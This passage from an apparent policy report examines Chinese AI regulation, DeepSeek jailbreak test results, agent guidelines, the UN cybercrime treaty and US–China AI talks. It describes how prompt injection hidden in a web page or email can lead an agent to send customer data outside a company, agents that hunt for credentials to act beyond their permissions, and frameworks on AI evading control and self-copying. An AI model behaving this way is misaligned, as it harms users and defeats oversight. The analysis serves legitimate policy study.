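Their most striking evidence comes from American government tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model. Standard jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, produced harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. R1-0528 also accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models.

These results show that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak but not that political censorship was the reason. The company may have spent little on any kind of safety. Running the same jailbreaks on political questions would help settle this. If R1-0528 still refused to discuss Tiananmen while explaining how to commit a crime, that would suggest DeepSeek had put its effort into blocking political content. If both kinds of refusal failed, generally weak safeguards would be the more likely explanation. The tests also come from the government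 of a rival country and concern a model that DeepSeek has since replaced.

The main test in *InfoOps Bench* is a wider comparison, though it covers propaganda, not weapons. Quelle and colleagues took harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets, excluded those that a fact-check had found true, and asked the models to write posts promoting the rest. DeepSeek's V4 Pro kept the claim or made it worse 62% of the time, and V4 Flash did so 67% of the time. Training a model to avoid criticism of China evidently doesn't teach it to refuse propaganda in general.

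But models from the French company Mistral did so more than 87% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 45% of the time, and the Anthropic models between 9% and 13%. Mistral doesn't have to train its models to protect the Chinese Communist Party, so freedom from Chinese content rules doesn't guarantee better safeguards. A company's own choices seem to matter a great deal.

The opposite view is that a government learns to regulate AI by doing it, and can then apply those skills to other risks. The Carnegie Endowment history offers some support for this. China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes created the registration system that regulators later adapted for chatbots. CAC officials also learned from those rules what information to ask companies for and what was technically possible.

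That experience carried over from one form of information control to another, but knowing how to check answers about Xi Jinping doesn't give officials the skills to test for biological risk. Knight and Singer describe experiments in which people with varying levels of expertise work in a secure laboratory, with and without an AI's help, to find out whether the AI makes dangerous work easier.

Some Chinese institutions have begun to develop these skills. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a major state-backed research institution, tested 18 language models in seven areas of severe risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of strategic deception in several, according to Knight and Singer. The lab had also helped draft the 2024 TC260 document, so the people writing the content rules already had some contact with this expertise.

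This makes it less likely that content rules have prevented China from studying catastrophic risks, and it means that a lack of experts does not fully explain what the 2025 standard leaves out. Regulators could have turned the 2024 warning about weapons into a required test, using procedures that companies already follow. They may have meant to deal with such dangers elsewhere, since this standard is mainly for services that can influence public opinion. But the approval system that grew out of the party's fear of dissent still requires companies to test what a chatbot says about the party, but not whether it can help someone make a weapon.

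## The rules of 2025 and 2026 on companions, agents and loss of control

China's chatbot tests cover what a model tells its users, but an AI agent can also cause harm by what it does. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by Chinese lawyers on Mondaq, notes that an agent can "do wrong" as well as "say wrong". For example, a customer service agent that should only look up orders might issue refunds, and a programming agent might delete a database.

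Between September 2025 and May 2026, Chinese authorities published a safety framework, rules on AI companions and guidelines on agents. These documents support claim 3 if they show that officials now worry about what AI does, since Western governments also want agents to stay within their instructions. They support claim 1 only if officials connect failures to follow instructions with the party's hold on power.

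### The safety framework and emergency plans

TC260, the committee behind the chatbot standards, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It wrote the framework with CNCERT, the national team that responds to cyberattacks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the framework covers risks inherent in the technology, risks from particular applications and risks to society. These risks include help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and the loss of human control. The framework would grade systems by where and how widely people use them, and by how intelligent they are.

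The 2025 version of the framework added "prevent loss of control" as a principle and called for more agreement on tackling that danger together. Zhang and colleagues describe loss of control as an AI evading its creators, gathering resources and copying itself to gain power, which is close to what Musk and Hinton fear. But the framework is guidance that no company has to follow. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's existing regulation mainly targets harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

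China also added AI to its emergency planning in February 2025, when a new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues think this shows that officials are seriously considering AI disasters, which they define as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The listing alone is weak evidence of that, and since the list also includes network data security, officials may have had cyberattacks in mind.

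Two months later, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. He was speaking to his own officials, so this is better evidence of what leaders want than a speech to foreigners would be. His stated aim, to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, doesn't show what he thought might go wrong.

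TC260 followed in September 2025 with an emergency guide for companies that offer generative AI. It defines ten types of incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. The advice follows the four phases that Chinese law uses for other emergencies:

1. Companies prevent incidents where they can and prepare for the rest.
2. They monitor their systems, including what goes in and comes out, and give early warning.
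3. They respond when an incident happens.
4. They recover and assess how well they responded.

Zhang and colleagues want to strengthen the first two phases with frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer commits to test its models for dangerous abilities, defines the level at which each ability becomes too risky, and sets out the protections it will add if a model reaches that level. Several Western AI companies already have such policies. A California law in force since January 2026 requires them from large developers and covers help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control.

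China has a voluntary template for such a policy. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before work continues. A model that crosses a red line, for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can face limits on its release or further development.

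In November 2025 a government-affiliated research institute reported on tests of 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and offensive hacking but has not published the results. The chatbot standard lacks tests of these kinds, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make tests for catastrophic risk compulsory.

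### Companions and emotional dependence

In April 2026 China issued interim measures on human-like interactive services, which came into force on 15 July. In Zhao's *China's new AI rules*, a lawyer who follows Chinese regulation traces the measures to the rapid growth of AI companions, emotional chatbots and digital avatars. The worry was that these products might manipulate users, especially children and older people, harm them psychologically or make them emotionally dependent. Filters for political speech do not address these problems, which Zhao notes go well beyond content moderation.

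The rules had a visible effect before they came into force. In July the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the deadline approached. A headline beside Zhu's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026) said the two companies' chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, had taken their "agent" functions offline at the same time. Users complained that this was too sweeping and suggested identity checks or paid options instead. The *Post*'s description suggests these "agents" were closer to companions than to software that books tickets or edits files.

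Fear of protest does not easily explain these rules. Talking to an AI companion every night is unlikely to make a lonely person join a protest, and the censorship studies suggest that officials care most about speech that brings people together. A company could use a trusted companion to spread political ideas, and the agent guidelines of May 2026 mention human-like technology that spreads "harmful values". But the same passage also mentions addiction and emotional dependence among children and older people, concerns that Western regulators could share without helping Beijing censor anyone.

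### The agent guidelines of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. The guidelines call for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation;
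- decisions that an agent may make on its own.

Under the guidelines, users should always know what an agent is doing and have the final say, and agents should not exceed the authority they are given. The guidelines don't specify which decisions an agent may make itself and which need the user's permission. A developer would still have to ask, for instance, whether an agent needs permission for each payment or may pay bills from a supplier the user has approved.

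The guidelines also propose different levels of oversight for different uses. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and other regulators would decide where companies may use agents and apply "filing requirements, testing, and product recalls". For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely mostly on companies assessing themselves and on platforms setting rules. Recalls would be useful if an agent turned out to be dangerous after release, but they wouldn't help against copies of an open-weight model.

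Most of this is a plan for future rules. The Mondaq article calls the guidelines a policy document, and much of their text asks officials and companies to "explore" or "study" something. When Beijing's city government issued measures to promote agents in October 2026, it still spoke of exploring a tiered system of supervision, according to Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026).

"Loss of control" also has a more modest meaning in the guidelines than in the 2025 framework. They list "loss of operational control" after poisoned data, privacy leaks, altered algorithms and software vulnerabilities. In the accompanying interview, a CAC official mentioned it alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. The term seems to refer more to mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, than to an agent seizing power. Safeguards against such mistakes, such as limits on an agent's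 access and records of its actions, might still help with the larger danger.

*Anquan* has a similarly practical meaning in the opening principles. In Sinocism's bilingual text, agents must be *anquan*, reliable, and trustworthy throughout development and use, which are qualities of a product. The term may also include political security here, but the sentence makes sense without that meaning.

The guidelines do not mention agents that do the work of an organiser, although such agents are among the systems the party has most reason to fear. The phrase "social mobilisation" does not appear in Geopolitechs' translation. Regulators may have thought it unnecessary to repeat the phrase, since the guidelines are supposed to fit with existing rules and the 2023 chatbot measures already contain it.

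Political control does appear in other parts of the text. The guidelines require agents to respect "mainstream societal values" and encourage media organisations and platforms to develop agents for moderation and "public opinion guidance". The section on public safety calls for better recognition of "abnormal behavior". An agent that watches video for unusual behaviour could find a child lost in a station, but it could also detect a small group gathering outside a government office.

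### The push to use more agents

The guidelines promote agents in 19 areas, including courts, government approvals, hospitals, banks and power grids. They carry out an August 2025 policy in which the State Council (2025) set adoption targets for new smart devices, agents and similar applications of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

Beijing's city government offers companies up to 30 million yuan (about $4.2 million) for qualifying projects, including computing capacity and software upgrades. It also supports research into models that keep learning after release and evolve on their own. Lin Jianhua, an official at the city's development commission, said the aim was to keep pushing past the upper limits of intelligence. This is in some tension with TC260's 2024 advice to be cautious about AI that modifies itself. A city official doesn't speak for the national leadership, but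 Lin evidently didn't expect to get into trouble for stating this aim.

China's policy on AI agents also reflects national security concerns about industry. A little over two weeks before the guidelines came out, China blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The policy summary *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes this as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive. But Beijing could want to keep foreign companies from acquiring the technology without fearing the technology itself.

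Geopolitechs finds that many Chinese experts think American fears about runaway agents are overstated. In their view, such scenarios assume that an agent has unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can limit its computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. Hinton argues that a clever enough system would persuade people not to do this, a possibility the guidelines don't address. Geopolitechs summarises the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way."

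### OpenClaw and the rules for phones

Open-source agents have spread quickly in China since late 2025. One of them, OpenClaw, was familiar enough that Xinhua illustrated *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) with a photograph of it running on a phone in Zhejiang province that March. Zhao describes security research that found three main problems with open-source agents: stolen login details, leaks of company data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

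The Mondaq article explains how prompt injection can work. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or PDF. A company's agent opens it during its normal work and mistakes the instruction for part of its task. The agent then collects customer data and sends it to an address outside the company. Neither the attacker nor the agent needs a political purpose, and a company in London would have the same problem as one in Shanghai.

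A state research institute gave a similar warning on 6 November 2026. *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a People's Daily Online article republished by the financial site Eastmoney, reports that the institute's list of ten risks from agents included "unauthorised autonomous action". An agent that lacks permission for a task may look for login details that give it more access and carry on without asking the user. This can lead to deletions and other high-risk operations with no record of approval. It is a small version of the loss of control that worries Western researchers, because the agent gets around a limit to finish its work.

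On the same day, the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices sold with an agent already installed. Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reported that it covers permissions, data security and how agents carry out tasks. Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规* gives more detail:

- **Testing.** The device must pass checks with its agent as part of the approval that phones need to connect to China's networks. These include an assessment of the risk of fraud.
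- **Updates.** Before a company sends out a new version of an agent, it must give the ministry a plan that says when, to whom and for what uses. Experts assess the plan, and the company reports back afterwards.
- **Other apps.** Developers declare whether agents may operate their apps. If they don't agree, an agent may not force its way in.
- **Identity.** Each agent should have a unique code, based on new national standards for connecting agents.

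These duties concern the agent's behaviour and are more specific than those in the May guidelines. The ministry says they are meant to protect users and make them trust agents enough to buy the devices. In the same month, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary code on how agents should establish trust and connect with one another, as reported in Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

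The identity code could also serve political security. Investigators can use it to trace an agent that steals money back to its source, and the police might use it the same way to find the organiser of a protest if an agent sent the invitations. The published reasons for the code don't show that officials introduced it for this purpose.

Officials are now also concerned about what AI does, but they still devote a good deal of effort to controlling content. In its 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the city of Beijing removed 92,800 pieces of prohibited information, 2,337 accounts and 57 apps.

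### Whether *anquan* means stability

The language of official documents offers another way to look at motives. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compared AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including laws, executive orders and strategy documents, to find out whether the three governments meant the same thing by "safety".

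They moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) to rank the terms closest to "safety", or *anquan* in Chinese. For terms *x* and *y*:

NPMI = log₂[P(*x*,*y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*))] / −log₂ P(*x*,*y*)

P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(*x*,*y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the terms appear together more often than expected by chance.

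In the Chinese texts, "stability" (*wending*) came closest to *anquan*, with a score of 0.242. In the EU texts "health" came closest to "safety", and in the American ones "robustness" did. Guo and Zhang concluded that *anquan* in practice means keeping social order, and that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. If they are right, an agreement on AI safety could hide the fact that the governments want different things from it.

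The figures for China are too small to support this. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, but each mention normally falls in 15 overlapping windows, so the word occurs only about nine times. "Evaluation" scored almost as high, at 0.226, and "rights or interests" scored 0.225.

The ranking also depends on how the formula treats rare words. The published counts imply about 6,200 windows, of which 2,294, or 37%, contain *anquan*. "Stability" shares 128 of its 135 windows with *anquan*, about 2.6 times as many as expected by chance. "Rights or interests" shares all 75 of its windows, about 2.7 times as many as expected, and ranks lower only because NPMI scores the rarer pair lower when associations are about equally strong.

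The American comparison is weaker still, because "robustness" appears in only 15 windows in the US texts, the number a single mention would produce. Only the link between "safety" and "health" in the EU texts rests on many examples.

Even a much larger study of which words appear together could not reveal officials' motives. *Wending* can describe a society without unrest or a website that doesn't crash. Article 13 of China's 2023 chatbot measures, for example, requires companies to provide a "safe, stable and continuous" service. An official who fears protests and an engineer who wants to keep a server running could write the same phrase. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do, and the texts they studied end before the 2026 rules on companions and agents.

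Zhang and colleagues, however, found that TC260's framework, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law all cover dangerous weapons and loss of control. This shows that officials can name the same dangers even if *anquan* has a wider meaning than "safety". They could agree on how to test whether a model helps someone build a weapon without first agreeing on a definition of social stability. The overlap doesn't prove that the governments have the same motives, and Zhang and colleagues have a reason to emphasise it because they are arguing for wider use of frontier safety policies.

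### How much of the concern comes from fear for party rule

Most of the concern with what AI does seems to come from ordinary worries about cyberattacks, fraud, privacy and accidents. Officials and Chinese lawyers give these reasons, and the rules fit them. Permission limits and checks on updates, for example, protect a phone owner from theft, whether or not they also protect the party. CNCERT's part in the 2025 framework also suggests that cybersecurity specialists influenced it.

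Scientific advice probably mattered too, especially for the more extreme risks. In September 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan and other AI experts signed an international statement asking governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Five months later, the National Emergency Response Plan included AI. The timing is consistent with the experts having influenced the plan, but officials may already have been working on it, and no published record shows who persuaded them to include AI.

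Fear for party rule is easiest to see in the passages about values and public opinion, which continue the content controls of earlier years. It may also explain some of the concern for public safety. Freedom House has found that one person's death can quickly draw a crowd. If a hospital's AI agent gave patients the wrong medicine, officials might worry about a protest as well as the patients. The party would then have a political reason to prevent accidents, even if it never expected AI to challenge its power.

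There is much less evidence that leaders fear AI could take power from the party. They may discuss this in private, and the 2025 framework shows that specialists working for the government take loss of control seriously. But leaders who were mainly afraid of losing power to AI would have reason to start by restricting the agents closest to their own power, such as those that help decide court cases, approve government business or run police surveillance. The May guidelines list these among the uses China should develop.

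## Information control at the United Nations, from 2011 to the cybercrime convention

Chinese censors can't delete posts from foreign apps such as Telegram, which the protesters of November 2022 relied on. Beijing needs help from foreign governments to stop people abroad from publishing what it forbids at home. It has sought that help at the United Nations since 2011, and the results test claim 4, that Beijing needs foreign help on terms the West can accept.

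### The codes of conduct of 2011 and 2015

In September 2011 the UN ambassadors of China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed an "international code of conduct for information security". *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (Li, Churkin and colleagues, 2011) presented the code as a draft General Assembly resolution, which states could then follow voluntarily.

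Parts of the code would have suited most governments, such as promises not to use computer networks for aggression and to help poorer countries improve their security. But states would also have promised to help one another suppress material that encourages terrorism, separatism or extremism, and any information that threatens the "political, economic and social stability" of another country. A government that signed could have faced a request to silence Tibetan exiles who campaign for independence. Another clause would have given people the freedom to find and share information only if they complied with national laws.

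"Information security" in this sense covers what people say online as well as the machines they use. Western governments prefer "cybersecurity", which usually means protecting computers, networks and data from attack. A virus in a power station is a problem under both terms, but an accurate report of a protest is a problem only under "information security". The broader term makes the two sides sound closer than they are. For example, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, quoted by Segal in *China and Information vs. Cyber Security*, described information and internet security as "a common challenge facing all countries".

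McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, traced the code to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional group that includes China and Russia and was set up partly to fight "terrorism, separatism and extremism". Its members signed an agreement on information security in 2009. Some of the ideas were older. In 1999, Russia had told the UN that states might use information to undermine one another's political systems. McKune concluded that the members considered control of online content essential to keeping their governments in power. This supports claim 1 on dissent, but also shows that the fear long predates modern AI.

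The group's six members submitted a revised code in January 2015. They replaced the reference to national laws with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, but quoted mainly the passage that allows governments to restrict expression. They also left out the right to privacy. McKune thought the new version might win more support because Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 had made many countries resent American power over the internet.

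The General Assembly adopted neither version. Governments disagreed about who should run the internet as well as about censorship. The codes treated internet policy as a sovereign right of states, while the United States and its allies wanted companies and civil society to share in decisions. The Internet Governance Project's *Russia & China propose UN General Assembly Resolution on “information security”* called the 2011 proposal a "futile attempt to overlay territorial sovereignty" on the internet. The sponsors also offered little in return for help with censorship. Their promise not to attack other countries' networks was voluntary, and McKune notes that China often cited the code as proof of its good faith when other governments accused it of hacking.

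In the same years, a smaller UN group of government experts worked on cyberattacks between states. It agreed that sovereignty applies online and recommended voluntary norms and measures to prevent conflict. China and Russia could therefore agree with Western governments about how states should behave in cyberspace while still disagreeing about limits on citizens' speech.

### Speech offences in the cybercrime negotiations

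An international convention on cybercrime had existed since 2001, but China, Russia, India and Brazil had not joined it. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to approve a Russian resolution to write a new one, as reported in Gazeta's *ONU aprova decisão para criação de tratado para combater o cibercrime*. The United States and the European Union opposed the resolution.

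Russia's draft, *United Nations Convention on Countering the Use of Information and Communications Technologies* (2021), would have required every member to punish several kinds of speech. They included:

- calls for "subversive or armed activities" to overthrow another country's government by force;
- advocacy or justification of terrorism;
- material that calls for unlawful acts out of political, ideological or religious hatred;
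- denial or approval of the crimes judged at Nuremberg.

Several Western countries also ban some of this speech, but governments disagree about who counts as an extremist or a terrorist. Other delegations kept the content offences out of the immediate talks by moving them to a list of contested proposals.

In January 2023 Chinese diplomats added a new proposal to the main negotiating text of the cybercrime convention. It would have criminalized publishing false information "that could result in serious social disorder", including information about natural and man-made disasters, according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*.

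The proposal came less than two months after the Urumqi fire. The reporting does not connect the two, but the fire shows how the offence could have worked. If Chinese officials had ruled the Uyghur groups' higher death toll false, they could have treated publishing it as a crime, and treaty members would have had a similar offence in their own law.

Negotiators left all these speech offences out of the final treaty. The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) requires members to punish hacking, illegal interception, damage to data or computer systems, and trade in tools for these crimes. It also covers computer forgery, online fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming, and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

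### Evidence for crimes outside the treaty

The treaty also requires governments to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not it involves a computer. Walker and Oliveira (2024) say in *The final call* that many countries mainly wanted a wide scope for collecting evidence, and that they achieved it.

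This could bring back some of the speech offences that negotiators had dropped. Inciting subversion carries up to five years in prison in China, and longer for ringleaders, so it meets the four-year threshold. Chinese police who suspect a blogger of it could ask another country's government for the contents of the blogger's email account with a company there, even though the treaty itself doesn't make subversion a crime.

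*Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*, by the American free speech group FIRE, adds that the government asking for data can request secrecy, so the blogger might never find out. FIRE also fears that governments will lengthen sentences for speech to meet the threshold. It points to a Malaysian bill that sets a prison term of up to seven years for making realistic computer-generated content with intent to break another law. Critics worry that the authorities could use the bill against satire.

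Negotiators added several safeguards. Article 6 requires members to apply the treaty consistently with their obligations under human rights law. It also rules out any reading that permits the "suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms", including freedom of expression and peaceful assembly. Article 24 provides for independent review and effective remedies. A government may refuse a request for help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. In August 2024, Iran forced votes on removing some of the human rights provisions and lost all of them.

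The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, supported the treaty because of these provisions. In its *FOC Joint Statement on the Adoption of the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2025), the coalition calls them binding legal obligations and expects members to apply them in good faith. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free speech organisation, considers Article 6 important in theory but finds that the treaty lacks specific safeguards for many of the police powers it creates. The organisation also expects cooperation with governments that have weaker protections to start a "race to the bottom".

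The treaty's safeguards should work best where a judge can stop the government from handing over data. They offer less protection when both governments punish the same speech, since neither has a reason to object. The treaty is therefore more likely to help Beijing get evidence from governments that share its view of dissent than from Western ones.

No government has to follow any of these rules yet, because the treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024, and 71 states and the European Union signed it at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) lists 96 signatories but only three ratifications as of early December 2026. China, Russia, Iran, Britain and France have signed. The United States has not, and a State Department spokesperson told The Record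 after the ceremony that the government was still reviewing the text.

Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam were the three states that had ratified the convention, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Qatar refused to be bound by the convention's articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying they conflicted with Islamic law and its own legislation.

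### China's 2026 proposal on AI and false information

When the General Assembly adopted the treaty, it also asked for a draft protocol, an additional agreement that could add more crimes. Russia's deputy foreign minister has called this expansion a near-term priority. In TASS's *Russia urges UN member states to join cybercrime convention*, he also described the treaty as one on "international information security", the term from the failed codes.

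China submitted its own proposal in August 2026. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), the proposal would criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI. It also covers terrorism, extortion, gambling and other offences. Companies that supply advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they should have known that criminals were using those services. Russia's draft is broader and includes extremism, public disorder and offences involving "historical content".

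The Chinese proposal takes up the 2023 idea and adds AI. It is the clearest case of Beijing asking other governments for help against a political danger it sees in the technology, namely what people might say with it.

Western governments want a narrower protocol or none. The EU has asked for evidence of gaps in existing law and for offences specific to computers, and Norway and Britain take similar positions. The United States has questioned whether to negotiate a protocol before anyone has tested the main treaty, as CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* reports. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador support continuing the talks but want a limited protocol, so the division isn't simply between China and the West. Governments are due to discuss the matter in January 2027.

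Anjum and Abdalla point out that the treaty can already cover crimes committed with AI. If someone clones a manager's voice to trick an employee into sending money, Article 13 applies because it covers deception through a computer system for financial gain. Prosecutors don't need a new offence for this, but they would need one to punish someone for a false story that had nothing to do with theft or fraud. The two sides disagree about that kind of offence.

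### Sovereignty in China's proposals for AI

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for AI to stay under human control and for tests based on levels of risk, both of which Western governments could support. It also asks AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws, and opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social order.

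"Interference" can refer to a foreign government paying for thousands of fake accounts, but Beijing could also apply it to a chatbot that gives Chinese users an accurate answer about Tiananmen. An American company that promised to obey local law in China would have to censor that answer.

More recent statements put less emphasis on disinformation but still defend sovereignty. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, doesn't mention disinformation. It asks countries to respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and not to interfere in one another's affairs. It also opposes attacks on power, water and other critical infrastructure, and calls for global standards for testing the risks of large AI models.

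The proposal for testing standards doesn't specify which risks the tests would cover, though it looks like a good basis for cooperation. China's chatbot standard counts violations of the core socialist values as risks. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, gave the 2023 chatbot measures, which include political restrictions, as his first example of how China keeps AI "safe, secure and controllable" (Sun (2026), *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). Before agreeing to common tests, Western negotiators would have to find out whether "risk" means help with a pathogen, criticism of the party, or both.

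### Where Chinese and Western concerns meet

Western governments also worry about disinformation made with AI, especially when a foreign state hides its part in it. They usually object that a claim is false or that its source is concealed, while Beijing also objects to some true information. Some cases would still worry both sides:

| Case | Beijing's concern | Western concern | Room for agreement |
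|---|---|---|---|
| An exile uses AI to translate a true report of a protest in China | It could spread unrest | None | None |
| A foreign government runs fake accounts written by AI | Hostile forces could turn people against the party | Foreign states could influence elections or divide the public | Little, because each side suspects the other of doing it |
| A forged video shows a president announcing a war | People might believe it before officials deny it | The same | Some, because the government concerned can say whether the video is real |
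| A criminal clones a voice to steal money | Loss to victims | The same | The cybercrime treaty covers it |
| A criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers | Harm to essential services | The same | The cybercrime treaty covers it |

The forged video is the most promising of the cases that the treaty doesn't clearly cover. To expose it, the two governments would only have to confirm quickly that a statement was not theirs. They wouldn't have to agree on which opinions are harmful, or even on what is true in general. Hinton expects no cooperation on fake videos, but governments could still want a way to expose forgeries made by criminals or pranksters.

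The two sides could agree on hacking and fraud because these crimes harm people in both countries, whatever their governments think of free speech. Fear for party rule isn't needed to explain that agreement. Beijing's proposals did reflect this fear in the codes and the offence of spreading false information. There Beijing needed foreign help, but it asked for help with censorship. Claim 4 therefore fails for the fear of dissent, at least in the form that Beijing has brought to the UN.

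The cybercrime treaty does little to address the fear of losing control of AI. Its main hacking offences require intent, so prosecutors would struggle to apply them to the developer of an AI agent that broke into another company's computers without anyone telling it to. In May 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported putting AI's effect on cybersecurity on the agenda of a UN working group, which could give governments a chance to discuss such cases without discussing speech.

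### Whether cooperation helps repression

Cooperating with Beijing on AI is also open to the moral objection that it could help the party repress people. The most direct way is evidence sharing, because a foreign government might hand over a dissident's messages. Technical help could also aid repression. If American researchers helped DeepSeek strengthen its safeguards against jailbreaks, its models might refuse to help with weapons, but people might also find it harder to get banned answers about Tiananmen from them.

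Cooperation can also make Chinese controls look respectable. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) raises the concern that the political restrictions in Chinese models could influence AI systems in other countries. Western governments could help spread these restrictions if they endorsed Chinese "safety" standards without checking what the standards test.

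The usual reply is that a narrow technical agreement doesn't have to do any of this. Governments can share a test for whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon without sharing anyone's personal data. They can warn each other that an AI agent has escaped its operators without discussing which opinions to allow. Such an agreement would give Chinese censors little new, since Chinese companies already test their models' political answers. Methods for making models refuse more reliably are harder to defend, because they work on any subject.

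This reply is convincing if the agreement stays narrow, but the cybercrime treaty shows how hard that can be. Negotiators removed the speech offences, but China and Russia proposed new ones less than two years after the treaty's adoption, before it had taken effect. Western governments can refuse to join a protocol that contains such offences, but they can't stop other countries from applying it among themselves. An agreement between only the United States and China would be easier to keep narrow, because neither could widen it without the other's consent.

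## US–China talks on AI from 2023 to November 2026

In three years the United States and China went from signing a general declaration on AI risk to agreeing to warn each other of serious incidents. Their talks are a more direct test than the UN negotiations of claim 4, that Beijing needs foreign help on terms the West can accept. American companies build the most capable models, so Beijing can get a warning about those models, or a promise to hold them back, only from the United States.

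### From Bletchley to the nuclear statement

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The declaration named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern but set no rules. On the second day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before release.

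American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting had no significant results, although the two sides identified some risks that needed more work. In public statements afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry.

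In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Sullivan, this took more than a year to negotiate, even though it sounds easy to accept. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies. Sullivan was in charge of the policy, so he has a reason to present the statement as an achievement. Still, if he is right about Russia, Beijing had to differ openly with Moscow to reach the agreement. The two leaders also called in general terms for care and responsibility in developing military AI, but they provided no means of checking compliance.

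### The Beijing summit and the first dialogue

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released a model called Mythos, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks worried senior officials in both countries. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their summit in Beijing in May. Two months later, Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the governments had announced few details.

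Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who came to lead the American side of the talks, doubted that there would be any discussions if China were leading in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said that Washington would put in place "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". Beijing insists on its own sovereignty over AI, so it is unlikely to accept rules made this way.

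Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, gave another American motive for the talks. Chow quotes her as saying that they let Washington see how Chinese AI is progressing and where it has weaknesses the United States might exploit. Chinese officials can read such remarks and have good reason to be careful about what they reveal.

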